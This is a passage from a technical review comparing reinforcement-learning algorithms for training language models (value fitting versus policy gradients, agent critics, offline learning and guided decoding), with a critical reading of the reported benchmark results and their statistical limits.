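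$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{k+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_k) + \log Z_k,$$

with $Z_k$ computed from the advantages. Since $\log Z_k$ is never negative, the latest policy never gets closer to the even mixture, and it circles outwards unless it starts there. Developers don't want to store hundreds of models and pick one for each response. Adding the reference penalty solves this, because for small enough steps the latest policy then converges, though to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

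Win rates also limit the effect of one extreme score. Against the station reference model, "Dunno" has a win rate of 0.35 and "Turn left" has a win rate of 0.76. Raising the reward of "Turn left" from 2 to 200 would increase its win rate only to 0.90. The policy would still learn any consistent errors the judge makes.

Direct value fitting loses one advantage when the reward changes during training. With a fixed reward and reference model, CBPO can keep the same target for a response throughout training, but a win rate against an old policy is out of date once the policy changes. Developers can still reuse the stored responses if they compare them with new ones again.

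## What have direct comparisons found?

Explicit policy updates and direct value fitting performed similarly in comparisons by Brown and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues. An ideal comparison would train the same model on the same prompts with the same reward, change only how the policy learns, and repeat every run several times. Brown and colleagues came closest to this when they compared KLQ with PPO, but they ran few repeats. Yuan and colleagues tested TBRM on larger models but changed more things at once. BPO beat GRPO by a much wider margin, but both of those methods update the policy explicitly, so the result doesn't compare the two approaches.

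### KLQ and PPO on human preferences

Brown and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, either to summarise Reddit posts or to write the last reply in a conversation from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Each run started from a model already fine-tuned for its task and generated 75,000 responses in about 390 batches of 192, with four gradient steps on each batch. A learned reward model based on Pythia-1B scored the summaries, and one based on GPT-2-large scored the dialogue replies.

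KLQ and PPO ended with similar penalised rewards on summarisation and dialogue, though KLQ was slightly behind at times on dialogue. They also took about the same time to run on four A100 GPUs. Both took 5 hours 16 minutes on summarisation, while on dialogue KLQ took 4 hours 34 minutes and PPO took 4 hours 32 minutes.

The two methods could tie at one value of $\beta$ but differ at others, so Brown and colleagues also trained models at a range of values and plotted each model's final reward score against its KL from the reference model. A better method would score higher at the same KL, but the two curves were much the same. Both curves also rose and fell irregularly, although a well-optimised policy's score should only rise with its KL. Noise of that size could easily hide a small difference between the methods.

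KLQ won more often than PPO at every value of $\beta$ on both tasks when GPT-4o mini judged the final models' responses. Its largest leads were on summaries at high values of $\beta$. The judge compared responses to 32 held-out prompts at each $\beta$, and received each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first response.

The error bars on these win rates are 80% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. If KLQ won 60% of 64 independent judgements, the 80% interval would run from about 52% to 68%. But the 64 judgements cover only 32 pairs of responses, and the judge's two verdicts on a pair are related. With 32 independent judgements, the 95% interval would run from 43% to 77%. Detecting a true win rate of 60% reliably would take about 200 prompts. The agreement across values of $\beta$ is some evidence for KLQ, because each value needed newly trained models.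 However, every comparison used the same 32 prompts, so if they happened to suit KLQ, they would have favoured it at every setting.

It is also unclear why the AI judge preferred KLQ when the rewards were equal. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ handles the KL penalty in a more principled way. A simpler possibility is that the judge and the reward model measured different things. The dialogue reward model was built to score helpfulness, while the judge's instructions also mentioned honesty, safety and clarity. Two policies with the same reward can differ on those by chance. Length may also explain the preference, since AI judges often favour longer answers. The test controlled only for the order of the responses and included no human judges.

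Some of the set-up favoured PPO. The experiments used the default settings of TRL, an open training library, and earlier work had optimised those settings for PPO. TRL's PPO also rescales the advantages in each batch, and nobody has worked out an equivalent step for KLQ. KLQ matched PPO despite these disadvantages, so it is unlikely to be much worse.

The reward models are a weak point. Brown and colleagues downloaded them and the fine-tuned starting models from a public repository, and say they found the quality of these models hard to evaluate. If a reward model is poor, two methods can get the same score from it while producing text of different quality, and only a better judge would reveal the difference.

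### TBRM, PPO and GRPO on mathematics

Yuan and colleagues used checkable rewards to train the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics. The training set had about 17,400 competition problems, all with whole-number answers that a program can check. They tested the models on six benchmarks. For three small ones (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, all from American school competitions), they averaged scores over 32 responses per problem. For MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, they generated one response per problem, always choosing the most likely next token.

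Averaging the six reported scores for each model gives the following:

| Method | Responses per problem in training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than the other methods with the same number of responses. These differences are small compared with the gains from training itself, which were 9 to 12 points for the smaller model and 16 to 20 for the larger one. Increasing the number of responses from one to four raised TBRM's scores by 1.6 and 2.5 points, which is also more than the gain from switching to TBRM from either other method.

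On individual benchmarks, TBRM was ahead in 16 of the 24 comparisons, level in four and behind in four. For example, PPO did better on AIME 2024 with the larger model, by 25.4% to 24.1%. The 24 comparisons are weaker evidence than 24 independent ones would be, because they come from only eight trained models, which make four pairs. TBRM had the higher average in all four pairs, which would happen about one time in sixteen if the methods were equally good. Yuan and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much results vary between runs of the same method.

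The learning rates may have helped TBRM. PPO and GRPO used settings close to those recommended by VERL, the training framework, and PPO's policy had a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$. TBRM used $2.5\times10^{-6}$, except in the one-response run with the larger model, which used $2\times10^{-6}$, so its learning rate was adjusted for at least one run. A higher learning rate could also explain part of TBRM's faster rise in reward early in training, which was clearest with the smaller model.

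The experiment ran PPO with only one response per problem, so it has no PPO result to compare with the four-response runs of GRPO and TBRM. GRPO can't run with one response because it compares responses within a group. PPO might have gained as much from the extra responses as TBRM did. If so, the larger model trained with PPO would have scored about 44.4%, slightly above GRPO.

Training limited responses to 2,048 tokens. That is enough for a typical worked solution, but current reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens. The methods should differ most on long responses, because a critic has to predict the outcome of unfinished reasoning from further away, GRPO spreads one advantage over more tokens, and TBRM has to learn more token probabilities from one equation. Yuan and colleagues found that the smaller model's responses grew longer during TBRM training with DeepSeek-R1's prompt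 format. They counted only responses that finished normally and did not compare the methods on length.

The savings over PPO (33% of the GPU memory and 22.5% of the time per step with the larger model) are the most reliable result. They come from having no critic, so they don't depend on the random seed.

### Tests of TBRM by other people

There is little evidence from outside the original team. One small study tested TBRM on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model trained with a modified version of TBRM solved 84% of the puzzles within sixteen attempts, compared with 74% for RLOO. But the model solved 76% with supervised training alone, so RLOO had made it slightly worse on this measure and was an easy baseline to beat.

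The modification also makes the result hard to credit to value fitting. The modified method samples several responses per puzzle and subtracts the average residual of the others from each response's residual. All of these residuals contain the same prompt value, so the subtraction removes it. The resulting loss is AGRO's up to a constant factor, and Cao and colleagues showed that the gradient of AGRO's loss is a policy gradient. The study also kept a little of the original TBRM loss, but its weight was at most 0.2, so most of the training signal was a policy gradient.

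The study then turned wrong answers into right ones by changing the puzzle's target to the number the model had reached. This raised single-attempt accuracy from 56% to 64%, a bigger gain than the new loss gave. Relabelling changes the training data rather than the update, and it needs a task where a wrong answer to one question correctly answers another. Most mathematics problems and nearly all preference tasks lack that property.

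Cheng and colleagues also trained models with TBRM, as a baseline for CBPO. CBPO outperformed TBRM by narrow margins, but both use value-fitting losses, so the results provide little evidence for choosing between value fitting and explicit policy updates.

### BPO and four other policy gradients

Song and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, on the English problems from the collection Yuan and colleagues used. In each of the 400 steps, the model generated 16 responses to each of 256 problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per response, and was then updated eight times. Each method therefore trained on about 1.6 million responses. Every method used the same learning rate, data and batch sizes, and none penalised divergence from a reference model.

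All four baselines build on GRPO's group comparison but treat tokens whose probabilities have changed in different ways:

- GRPO-ClipHigher is GRPO with DAPO's raised upper clipping limit.
- GSPO clips one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token.
- CISPO caps large importance ratios but keeps the gradient of every token.
- DPPO can drop a token once its probability has moved by more than 0.1.

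The table gives each method's accuracy at its best checkpoint, averaged over 32 responses per question.

| Benchmark | GRPO-ClipHigher | GSPO | DPPO | CISPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.6% | 50.3% | 55.8% | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 34.8% | 35.5% | 39.2% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 38.0% | 44.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 39.5% | 43.5% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 50.5% |

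BPO's lead ranges from 3.1 points over CISPO to 11.0 over GRPO-ClipHigher. The trained version of BPO is GRPO's policy gradient with a different weight, so the comparison tests whether a weight derived from a regression works better in that gradient than the usual importance ratio, but doesn't test value fitting.

BPO's new weight also determines which tokens drop out of the update. Suppose BPO uses the same upper limit as GRPO-ClipHigher, 1.28, and a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.01. GRPO-ClipHigher stops raising it at 0.0128, while BPO continues to about 0.25, where its smoothed weight reaches 1.28. If the token starts at 0.9, BPO stops at about 0.94 and GRPO-ClipHigher never stops. BPO therefore raises rare tokens further and limits increases for tokens that are already nearly certain, which should keep the policy more varied. This could explain much of its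 lead over GRPO-ClipHigher, regardless of the theory behind the weight. CISPO's result is consistent with this explanation, because CISPO also keeps the gradients of rare tokens and beat GRPO-ClipHigher by 7.9 points without using regression.

For the scores in the table, Song and colleagues evaluated each model every ten steps and picked the checkpoint with the best average on the same three benchmarks that they report. Choosing the highest of 40 noisy measurements inflates every method's score, but it does not seem to explain BPO's lead. After the last step, BPO scored 49.4% and the best baseline at that point, DPPO, scored 45.5%. This gap of 3.9 points is slightly wider than the gap between the peaks. CISPO had dropped at least 1.9 points from its peak.

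The gap is also too large to come from the sampling of test responses. The three benchmarks have 90 questions in total, so each average covers 2,880 responses and has a standard error from sampling of at most 0.9 points. This error doesn't include variation between training runs, and Song and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The BPO experiments reused the baselines' clipping settings from earlier papers without retuning them, although those papers used different models and batch sizes. GSPO's clipping range is only a few thousandths wide, so a poor setting could matter a lot. BPO seems less sensitive to its two constants, since varying them while training a 4-billion-parameter model made little difference to its accuracy.

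### How much weight the gaps can bear

Each of the three teams tested a method it had invented. This can bias a comparison even without bad faith, because people tend to keep adjusting their own method until it works and run the others at published settings. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, described earlier, better settings raised PPO from 18.0% to 44.4% on introductory problems. A one-point lead over PPO at near-default settings is therefore poor evidence that TBRM is the better algorithm.

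Repeated runs would help most with the small gaps. If runs of the same method typically differ from their average by about one point, reliably detecting a true one-point difference takes about 16 runs of each method. At that noise level, BPO's final lead of 3.9 points would be convincing from single runs, but it would be only suggestive if runs vary by two points. None of these experiments measured that variation, and 16 runs per method would take a great deal of compute at the scale of BPO's training.

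The theory also predicts the near-ties of KLQ and TBRM. Both methods trained on fresh responses, so the policy part of their expected gradient initially points in the same direction as an explicit policy update. The remaining differences, such as the step size and the baseline, are ones a policy-gradient method could adopt without becoming a value-fitting method.

It is hard to say which part of TBRM produced its lead, because it differs from PPO in several ways. It drops the critic and the clipping, makes only one update per batch and uses a different learning rate. Li and colleagues found that PPO itself became more stable with one update per batch. A more informative control for TBRM would be a policy gradient with no critic, one update per batch and a learning rate tuned with equal care. If TBRM still outperformed that control, the regression would be a more likely cause of its lead.

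The mathematics results also don't show how well these methods work on human preferences. In TBRM's experiments, a checker decided whether each answer was right, so optimising the reward harder could only improve the policy. With a learned reward, optimising harder can make the text worse. Of the three comparisons, only KLQ's used learned rewards, and it was small. The work cited here reports no results for TBRM or BPO on a preference task.

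In theory, the main advantage of value fitting is that it can learn from old responses without importance ratios, but neither KLQ nor TBRM was compared with a policy gradient method on such responses. OAPL's experiments come closest, but GRPO trained on much fresher responses than OAPL did, so the two methods were never compared on the same old data. A direct test would train both methods on the same buffer of old responses, then repeat the comparison with progressively older ones.

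## Which method suits agents, logged data and fixed models?

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on its own fresh answers to single prompts. That isn't always possible, because an agent's episodes may be too slow to generate in large numbers, a company may have only stored conversations to train on, and some models are too large or too widely used to retrain.

### Agents: one reward for many actions

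An agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools or talking to a user. It usually gets one reward, at the end of the episode. If a customer-service agent makes 30 tool calls and leaves the wrong entry in the database, you can't tell from the reward which call was the mistake, and GRPO would make all 30 less likely. VinePPO addresses this by returning to an intermediate point and trying several continuations, but agents often can't go back. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that agents send emails and delete files, which nobody can undo.

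Fresh episodes also take a lot of time and compute, because each turn has to wait for a tool and a second language model often simulates the user. Early in training, most episodes fail. If an agent completes 5% of its tasks, 66% of GRPO's groups of eight episodes contain no success and therefore give no training signal.

A critic that judges each action and learns from old episodes would help with both problems. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC), built one that writes text instead of producing a number. A single language model does all the work, using different prompts:

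1. It reads the episode so far and a proposed action, and predicts in a short summary what will happen next and whether the task will succeed.
2. To make a training target for that prediction, it takes the next observation from a stored episode, predicts what follows from there, and merges the two into one summary. This is bootstrapping in words, and it needs only one stored step.
3. It turns the prediction into a critique of the action.
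4. It rewrites the action in response to the critique. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the policy to produce the rewritten action directly.

Only the last step changes how the agent acts, so NLAC is an explicit policy-update method with a critic. It doesn't use a policy gradient or an importance ratio.

Hong and colleagues tested it on the game of 20 Questions and on τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests under a company's rules. GPT-5 played the other party in both. They trained on τ-bench's retail tasks and used its airline tasks only for testing. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

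| Method | 7B: 20 Questions | 7B: retail | 7B: airline | 32B: 20 Questions | 32B: retail | 32B: airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | 12.6% | 21% | 13% | 22.0% | 35% | 29% |
| PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 14% | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 11% | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| NLAC, fresh episodes | 26.0% | 42% | 22% | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |
| NLAC, half old episodes | 26.4% | 39% | 21% | 30.8% | 58% | 41% |

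NLAC's lead over the better of PPO and GRPO on retail tasks falls from 10 points with the smaller model to 4 with the larger one. A single run's score on 500 test scenarios has a standard error of about 2 points, so the airline result for the larger model is a tie. On hard mathematics problems, where the whole solution counts as one action, PPO was slightly ahead with the larger model, 73.4% to 72.7%.

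Filling half of each batch with old episodes made little difference to the scores and halved the number of new episodes. Hong and colleagues say NLAC needs up to nine times fewer episodes than GRPO and PPO on τ-bench, because it also learns from groups in which nearly every attempt fails. That comparison leaves out the extra computation NLAC needs to generate a prediction, a critique and a rewritten action for each action it trains on.

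On held-out retail episodes, the text critic explained 33% of the variance in rewards, while an ordinary numerical critic trained on the same episodes explained 41%. The text critic's benefit seems to come from rewriting actions. When Hong and colleagues instead sampled several actions and trained on the one with the best critique, the smaller model's retail score was 29%, compared with 42% with rewriting. Rewriting can produce actions that the policy would almost never have sampled. None of their main baselines combines rewriting with an untrained critic, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from training the critic.

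### The log-ratio as a score for each step

Oh and colleagues score an agent's steps without training a critic, using the log-ratio between a model trained with reinforcement learning and its reference model, which they call the "progress advantage". For the optimal policy, $\beta$ times this log-ratio equals the soft advantage, as in the token-level analysis of DPO. Unlike DPO's equation for a whole response, this equality holds even when tools and users reply unpredictably, because $Q^*$ already averages over their possible replies.

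In the earlier search-tool example, only page A can lead to a reward of 2. At $\beta=1$, the soft value is 0.717 before the search and 1.434 after page A, so choosing the better answer has an advantage of $2-1.434=0.566$, which is what the score measures. The remaining 1.434 of the reward is the 0.717 expected at the start plus 0.717 from the luck of getting page A. Because the score excludes this luck, it is useful for judging a step but is a weaker guide to whether the whole episode succeeded.

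Oh and colleagues ran each task eight times and kept the episode with the highest score. With Qwen3.5-9B, this gave an average success rate of 62.1% over four agent benchmarks. Picking an episode at random would give 54.7%, and picking a successful episode whenever one existed would give 67.5%. The best of three trained reward models reached 54.9%. Most of the improvement came from an online shopping task and an airline service task. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the selected episodes did slightly worse than a single run that always chose the most likely token. Oh and colleagues also chose the best-performing way to combine token scores for each task, which inflates the results, though they report that using one fixed method still beat the baselines.

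The progress advantage score was less reliable at predicting which episodes had succeeded. On retail service tasks, its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.72 for four agents, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90 for three of the four. On airline tasks, the progress advantage score did better than the judge for three of the four agents, but that test had only 50 episodes per agent.

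The right reference model can be hard to obtain because developers often publish a base model and a finished one but not the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. Oh and colleagues measured the effect of using a substitute by training their own 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Selecting attempts by score with the true reference yielded a successful one for all 64 puzzles, but using the public base model instead beat random selection by only 4.1 points. In a second game, where moves sometimes failed at random, selection was well short of perfect even with the true reference.

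Treating the log-ratio as an advantage also assumes that training reached the optimum of the penalised objective. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping keeps the policy near the reference in methods that have no KL penalty. But PPO and GRPO clip against a sampler that developers keep updating, so many small steps can still move the policy far from the reference.

### Logged data: improving on what people wrote

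A company may have thousands of scored conversations but no practical way to collect more. Supervised fine-tuning on all of them reproduces their average quality, while fine-tuning only on the best ones discards the information in the failures. Value fitting can use every conversation and combine a good opening from one with a good ending from another.

But the Bellman equation also needs values for tokens that never appear in the log, which a network can easily overestimate. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (ILQL), avoided asking about those tokens. They fit the state value only to the action values of logged tokens, with a lopsided squared error:

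$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad w = \begin{cases}\kappa & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s)\\ 1-\kappa & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At $\kappa=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged tokens, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best logged token. For example, if the log continues "Turn" with "around" (reward 1) 60% of the time and "left" (reward 2) 40% of the time, $V$ is 1.4 at $\kappa=0.5$ and 1.86 at $\kappa=0.9$. $Q$ is trained towards the immediate reward plus the next state's $V$, and a further loss lowers the values of tokens missing from the log.

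ILQL doesn't train a new policy from these values. It fine-tunes one model to imitate the log, $\hat\mu$, and adjusts that model's probabilities as it generates text:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \hat\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

Snell and colleagues also used the same values to train a policy with AWR's exponential weights. The policy's best score was a little lower, and its results varied about six times as much with the choice of settings.

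The experiments used GPT-2 small for two tasks. In Visual Dialogue, the model asks questions until a simulator can identify an image, and loses a point for each turn. A second version of the task also subtracts two points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no". In the Reddit task, the model writes comments that should avoid being flagged by a toxicity filter or attract upvotes. The upvotes in the training data came from people, but a classifier judged the new comments. In the table, "one-step values" means predicting the reward that followed in the log, without bootstrapping.

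| Method | Images, standard | Images, yes/no penalty | Reddit, toxicity | Reddit, upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on everything | −5.25 | −10.85 | −3.51 | 4.87 |
| Fine-tuning on the best | −5.07 | −7.48 | −0.74 | 7.06 |
| One-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | 0.0 | 6.23 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | 0.0 | 9.83 |

Imitation did as well as using a value function when the people in the logged data were already good at the task, as in the standard image game. A value function helped when the reward differed from what those people had been trying to do. Most of the gain in the yes/no and toxicity columns came from using any value function, and only the upvote task shows a large extra benefit from bootstrapping. ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised fine-tuning, and generation requires two networks.

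*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents direct Q-function optimisation (DQO), which puts the action values inside the policy. DQO uses the same formula and λ-returns as KLQ, which came a year later, but a separate network supplies the state value. Because DQO was designed for stored responses, this network would by default learn average values for the policy that generated them instead of the current policy. Ji and colleagues correct this with importance ratios. The correction matters during training but not at the optimum, where path consistency holds for text from any policy.

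DPO needs a better and a worse response to each prompt, so it can't use a mathematics problem for which every stored answer is wrong. DQO can still use those answers to train its value network. It can also learn from scores for individual steps, whereas DPO only compares whole responses. If the whole response counts as one action, DQO reduces to an earlier method, Direct Reward Optimization. Ji and colleagues report that DQO did better than the existing methods they tested on two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers, and improved further when they added step scores.

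Offline reasoning optimisation (OREO), which Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2024, similarly trains a policy and a value network together on the soft Bellman equation. They reported that it outperformed earlier offline methods on mathematics and a simulated household task, and they reused the value network to guide search at generation time.

The practical case for direct value fitting is clearest with logged data, although the fitted values can't make up for good responses missing from the log.

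### Fixed models: a second network that guides each token

ILQL's way of generating text also works for a model that nobody retrains, as long as its next-token probabilities are available. The missing part is the right value function. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, start from the fact that text is deterministic, which gives the optimal action value a simple form:

$$e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s,a\big]$$

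Here $R$ is the final reward when the reference model finishes the response. So a small network only has to predict how often the reference model's completions from a given point receive each reward. This is ordinary supervised learning with a fixed target and no bootstrapping. For rewards of 0 or 1, the network predicts a success probability $p$, and generation multiplies the token's reference probability by $1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$. The predictions don't depend on $\beta$, so one network works for any penalty strength.

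Earlier methods, such as controlled decoding, instead exponentiated the average reward, using $e^{p/\beta}$. Zhou and colleagues show how this can favour the wrong token. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.1, while another leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of the reference model's completions and 0 in the rest. The averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so controlled decoding favours the first token. But guidance continues after this token, so it can steer the completion towards the rare reward of 1. At $\beta=0.1$ the second token's soft value is about 0.70, and Q♯ favours it by a factor of about 400.

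Q♯ collects its training data by letting the guided model write up to a random point and the reference model finish. The network therefore learns about the text that it will later have to judge. After two rounds of this, Zhou and colleagues obtained these results on problems with checkable answers:

| Fixed model and test | Guide | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 1B | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
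| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 1B | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH | 1B | 60.6% | – | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH | 3B | 60.6% | – | 64.1% |

Q♯ is only slightly more accurate than controlled decoding, but it stays much closer to the reference model. Its KL divergence was 2.65, versus 6.39 for controlled decoding, on GSM8K, and 8.69 versus 26.8 on MATH with the 8B model. These tests don't include PPO or GRPO, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by not updating the model's weights.

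Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with policy updates on an artificial task. The model has to find a path through a graph with several branches from the starting point, and pretraining had taught it to choose among them at random. REINFORCE never did better than random choice and DPO's accuracy fell to zero, while Q♯ and controlled decoding were almost always right. The benefit may come from using a separate network more than from fitting values. Testing KLQ or TBRM, which fit values inside the original model, would help to separate these explanations.

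The main drawback of guidance is that it requires extra computation for every answer. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a network's size, so a 1B guide that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass adds about 12.5% to the computation of an 8B model and 1.4% to that of a 70B model. Zhou and colleagues got slightly better accuracy from a guide that reads each candidate token separately, but a 1B guide that checked 20 candidates this way at every position would need about 2.5 times as much computation as the 8B model itself.

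### How guidance errors build up, and how backtracking helps

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in a guide can add up over a long response. In its example, the reference model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and a response is acceptable only if it never contains *c*. A correct guide would rule out *c* and leave *a* and *b* equally likely. If the guide instead overrates any text ending in *a* by 10%, the guided model writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a response of 1,000 letters, this raises the expected number of *a*s from 500 to 524, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. At 10,000 letters the shift is 4.8 standard deviations, and the guided model's responses barely overlap with those it should write.

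A guide also has no effect if it detects a mistake one token late, because it then gives every possible next token the same score. Detecting the mistake would still be useful if the model could delete the bad token.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let it delete tokens. Write $\hat W(s)$ for the guide's estimate of $e^{V^*(s)/\beta}$. At each step, their method, VGB, either adds a token $a$, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\hat W(s,a)$, or removes the last one, with weight $\hat W(s)$. (Half the time it does nothing, which the proof requires.)

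A tree of all possible texts shows why this corrects errors. Each link joins a text to a one-token extension, and its weight is the reference probability of the longer text times that text's $\hat W$. VGB chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to their weights, so in the long run it visits each position in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response has only one link, and if its reward is known exactly, that link's weight is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is proportional to $\pi^*(y)$. Errors in $\hat W$ at unfinished texts therefore change how long the walk takes, but not the relative probabilities of the finished responses.

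VGB's guarantee requires many steps. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, the number of steps per run grows as the square of the response length, and the guarantee needs about as many runs as there are tokens. For 1,000 tokens, that is about a billion steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped at the first finished response, which takes much less computation but loses the guarantee. VGB came closer than ordinary guidance to the right mix of outputs on bracket-matching puzzles. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote Python test cases, VGB also came closer to the right mix of lengths, but not of data types.

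They also prove that errors don't build up in this way if the guide's values are exactly right for some reward, even if that reward is slightly wrong. Values defined by a policy's own log-ratios always meet this condition, but values from a separately trained network, such as Q♯'s, usually don't. This is a reason to fit the values inside the policy when developers can change the model's weights.

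### What developers say they use

Zhou and colleagues, who class DPO as a policy-based method, observed in early 2025 that developers trained most leading language models with methods of this kind. According to technical reports from that year, DeepSeek used GRPO for R1 and Alibaba used it for Qwen3. DeepSeek kept GRPO for V3.2 with changes for stability, including the filter on stale responses described earlier.

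Moonshot AI's reports on Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2 describe a squared loss derived from policy mirror descent. This loss matches OAPL's, except that it uses the plain average of the sampled responses' rewards instead of the log-average. Cohere's report on Command A mentions contrastive policy gradient, which compares the penalised rewards of two responses to the same prompt. This method has the same gradient as AGRO's loss for a group of two responses, up to a constant.

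Moonshot and Cohere train large models by regression on log-ratios, without a learned critic, so such losses are practical at scale. Their use doesn't show that these losses outperform GRPO, since a developer may choose an algorithm because it saves memory, suits existing software or was the first to work well enough.
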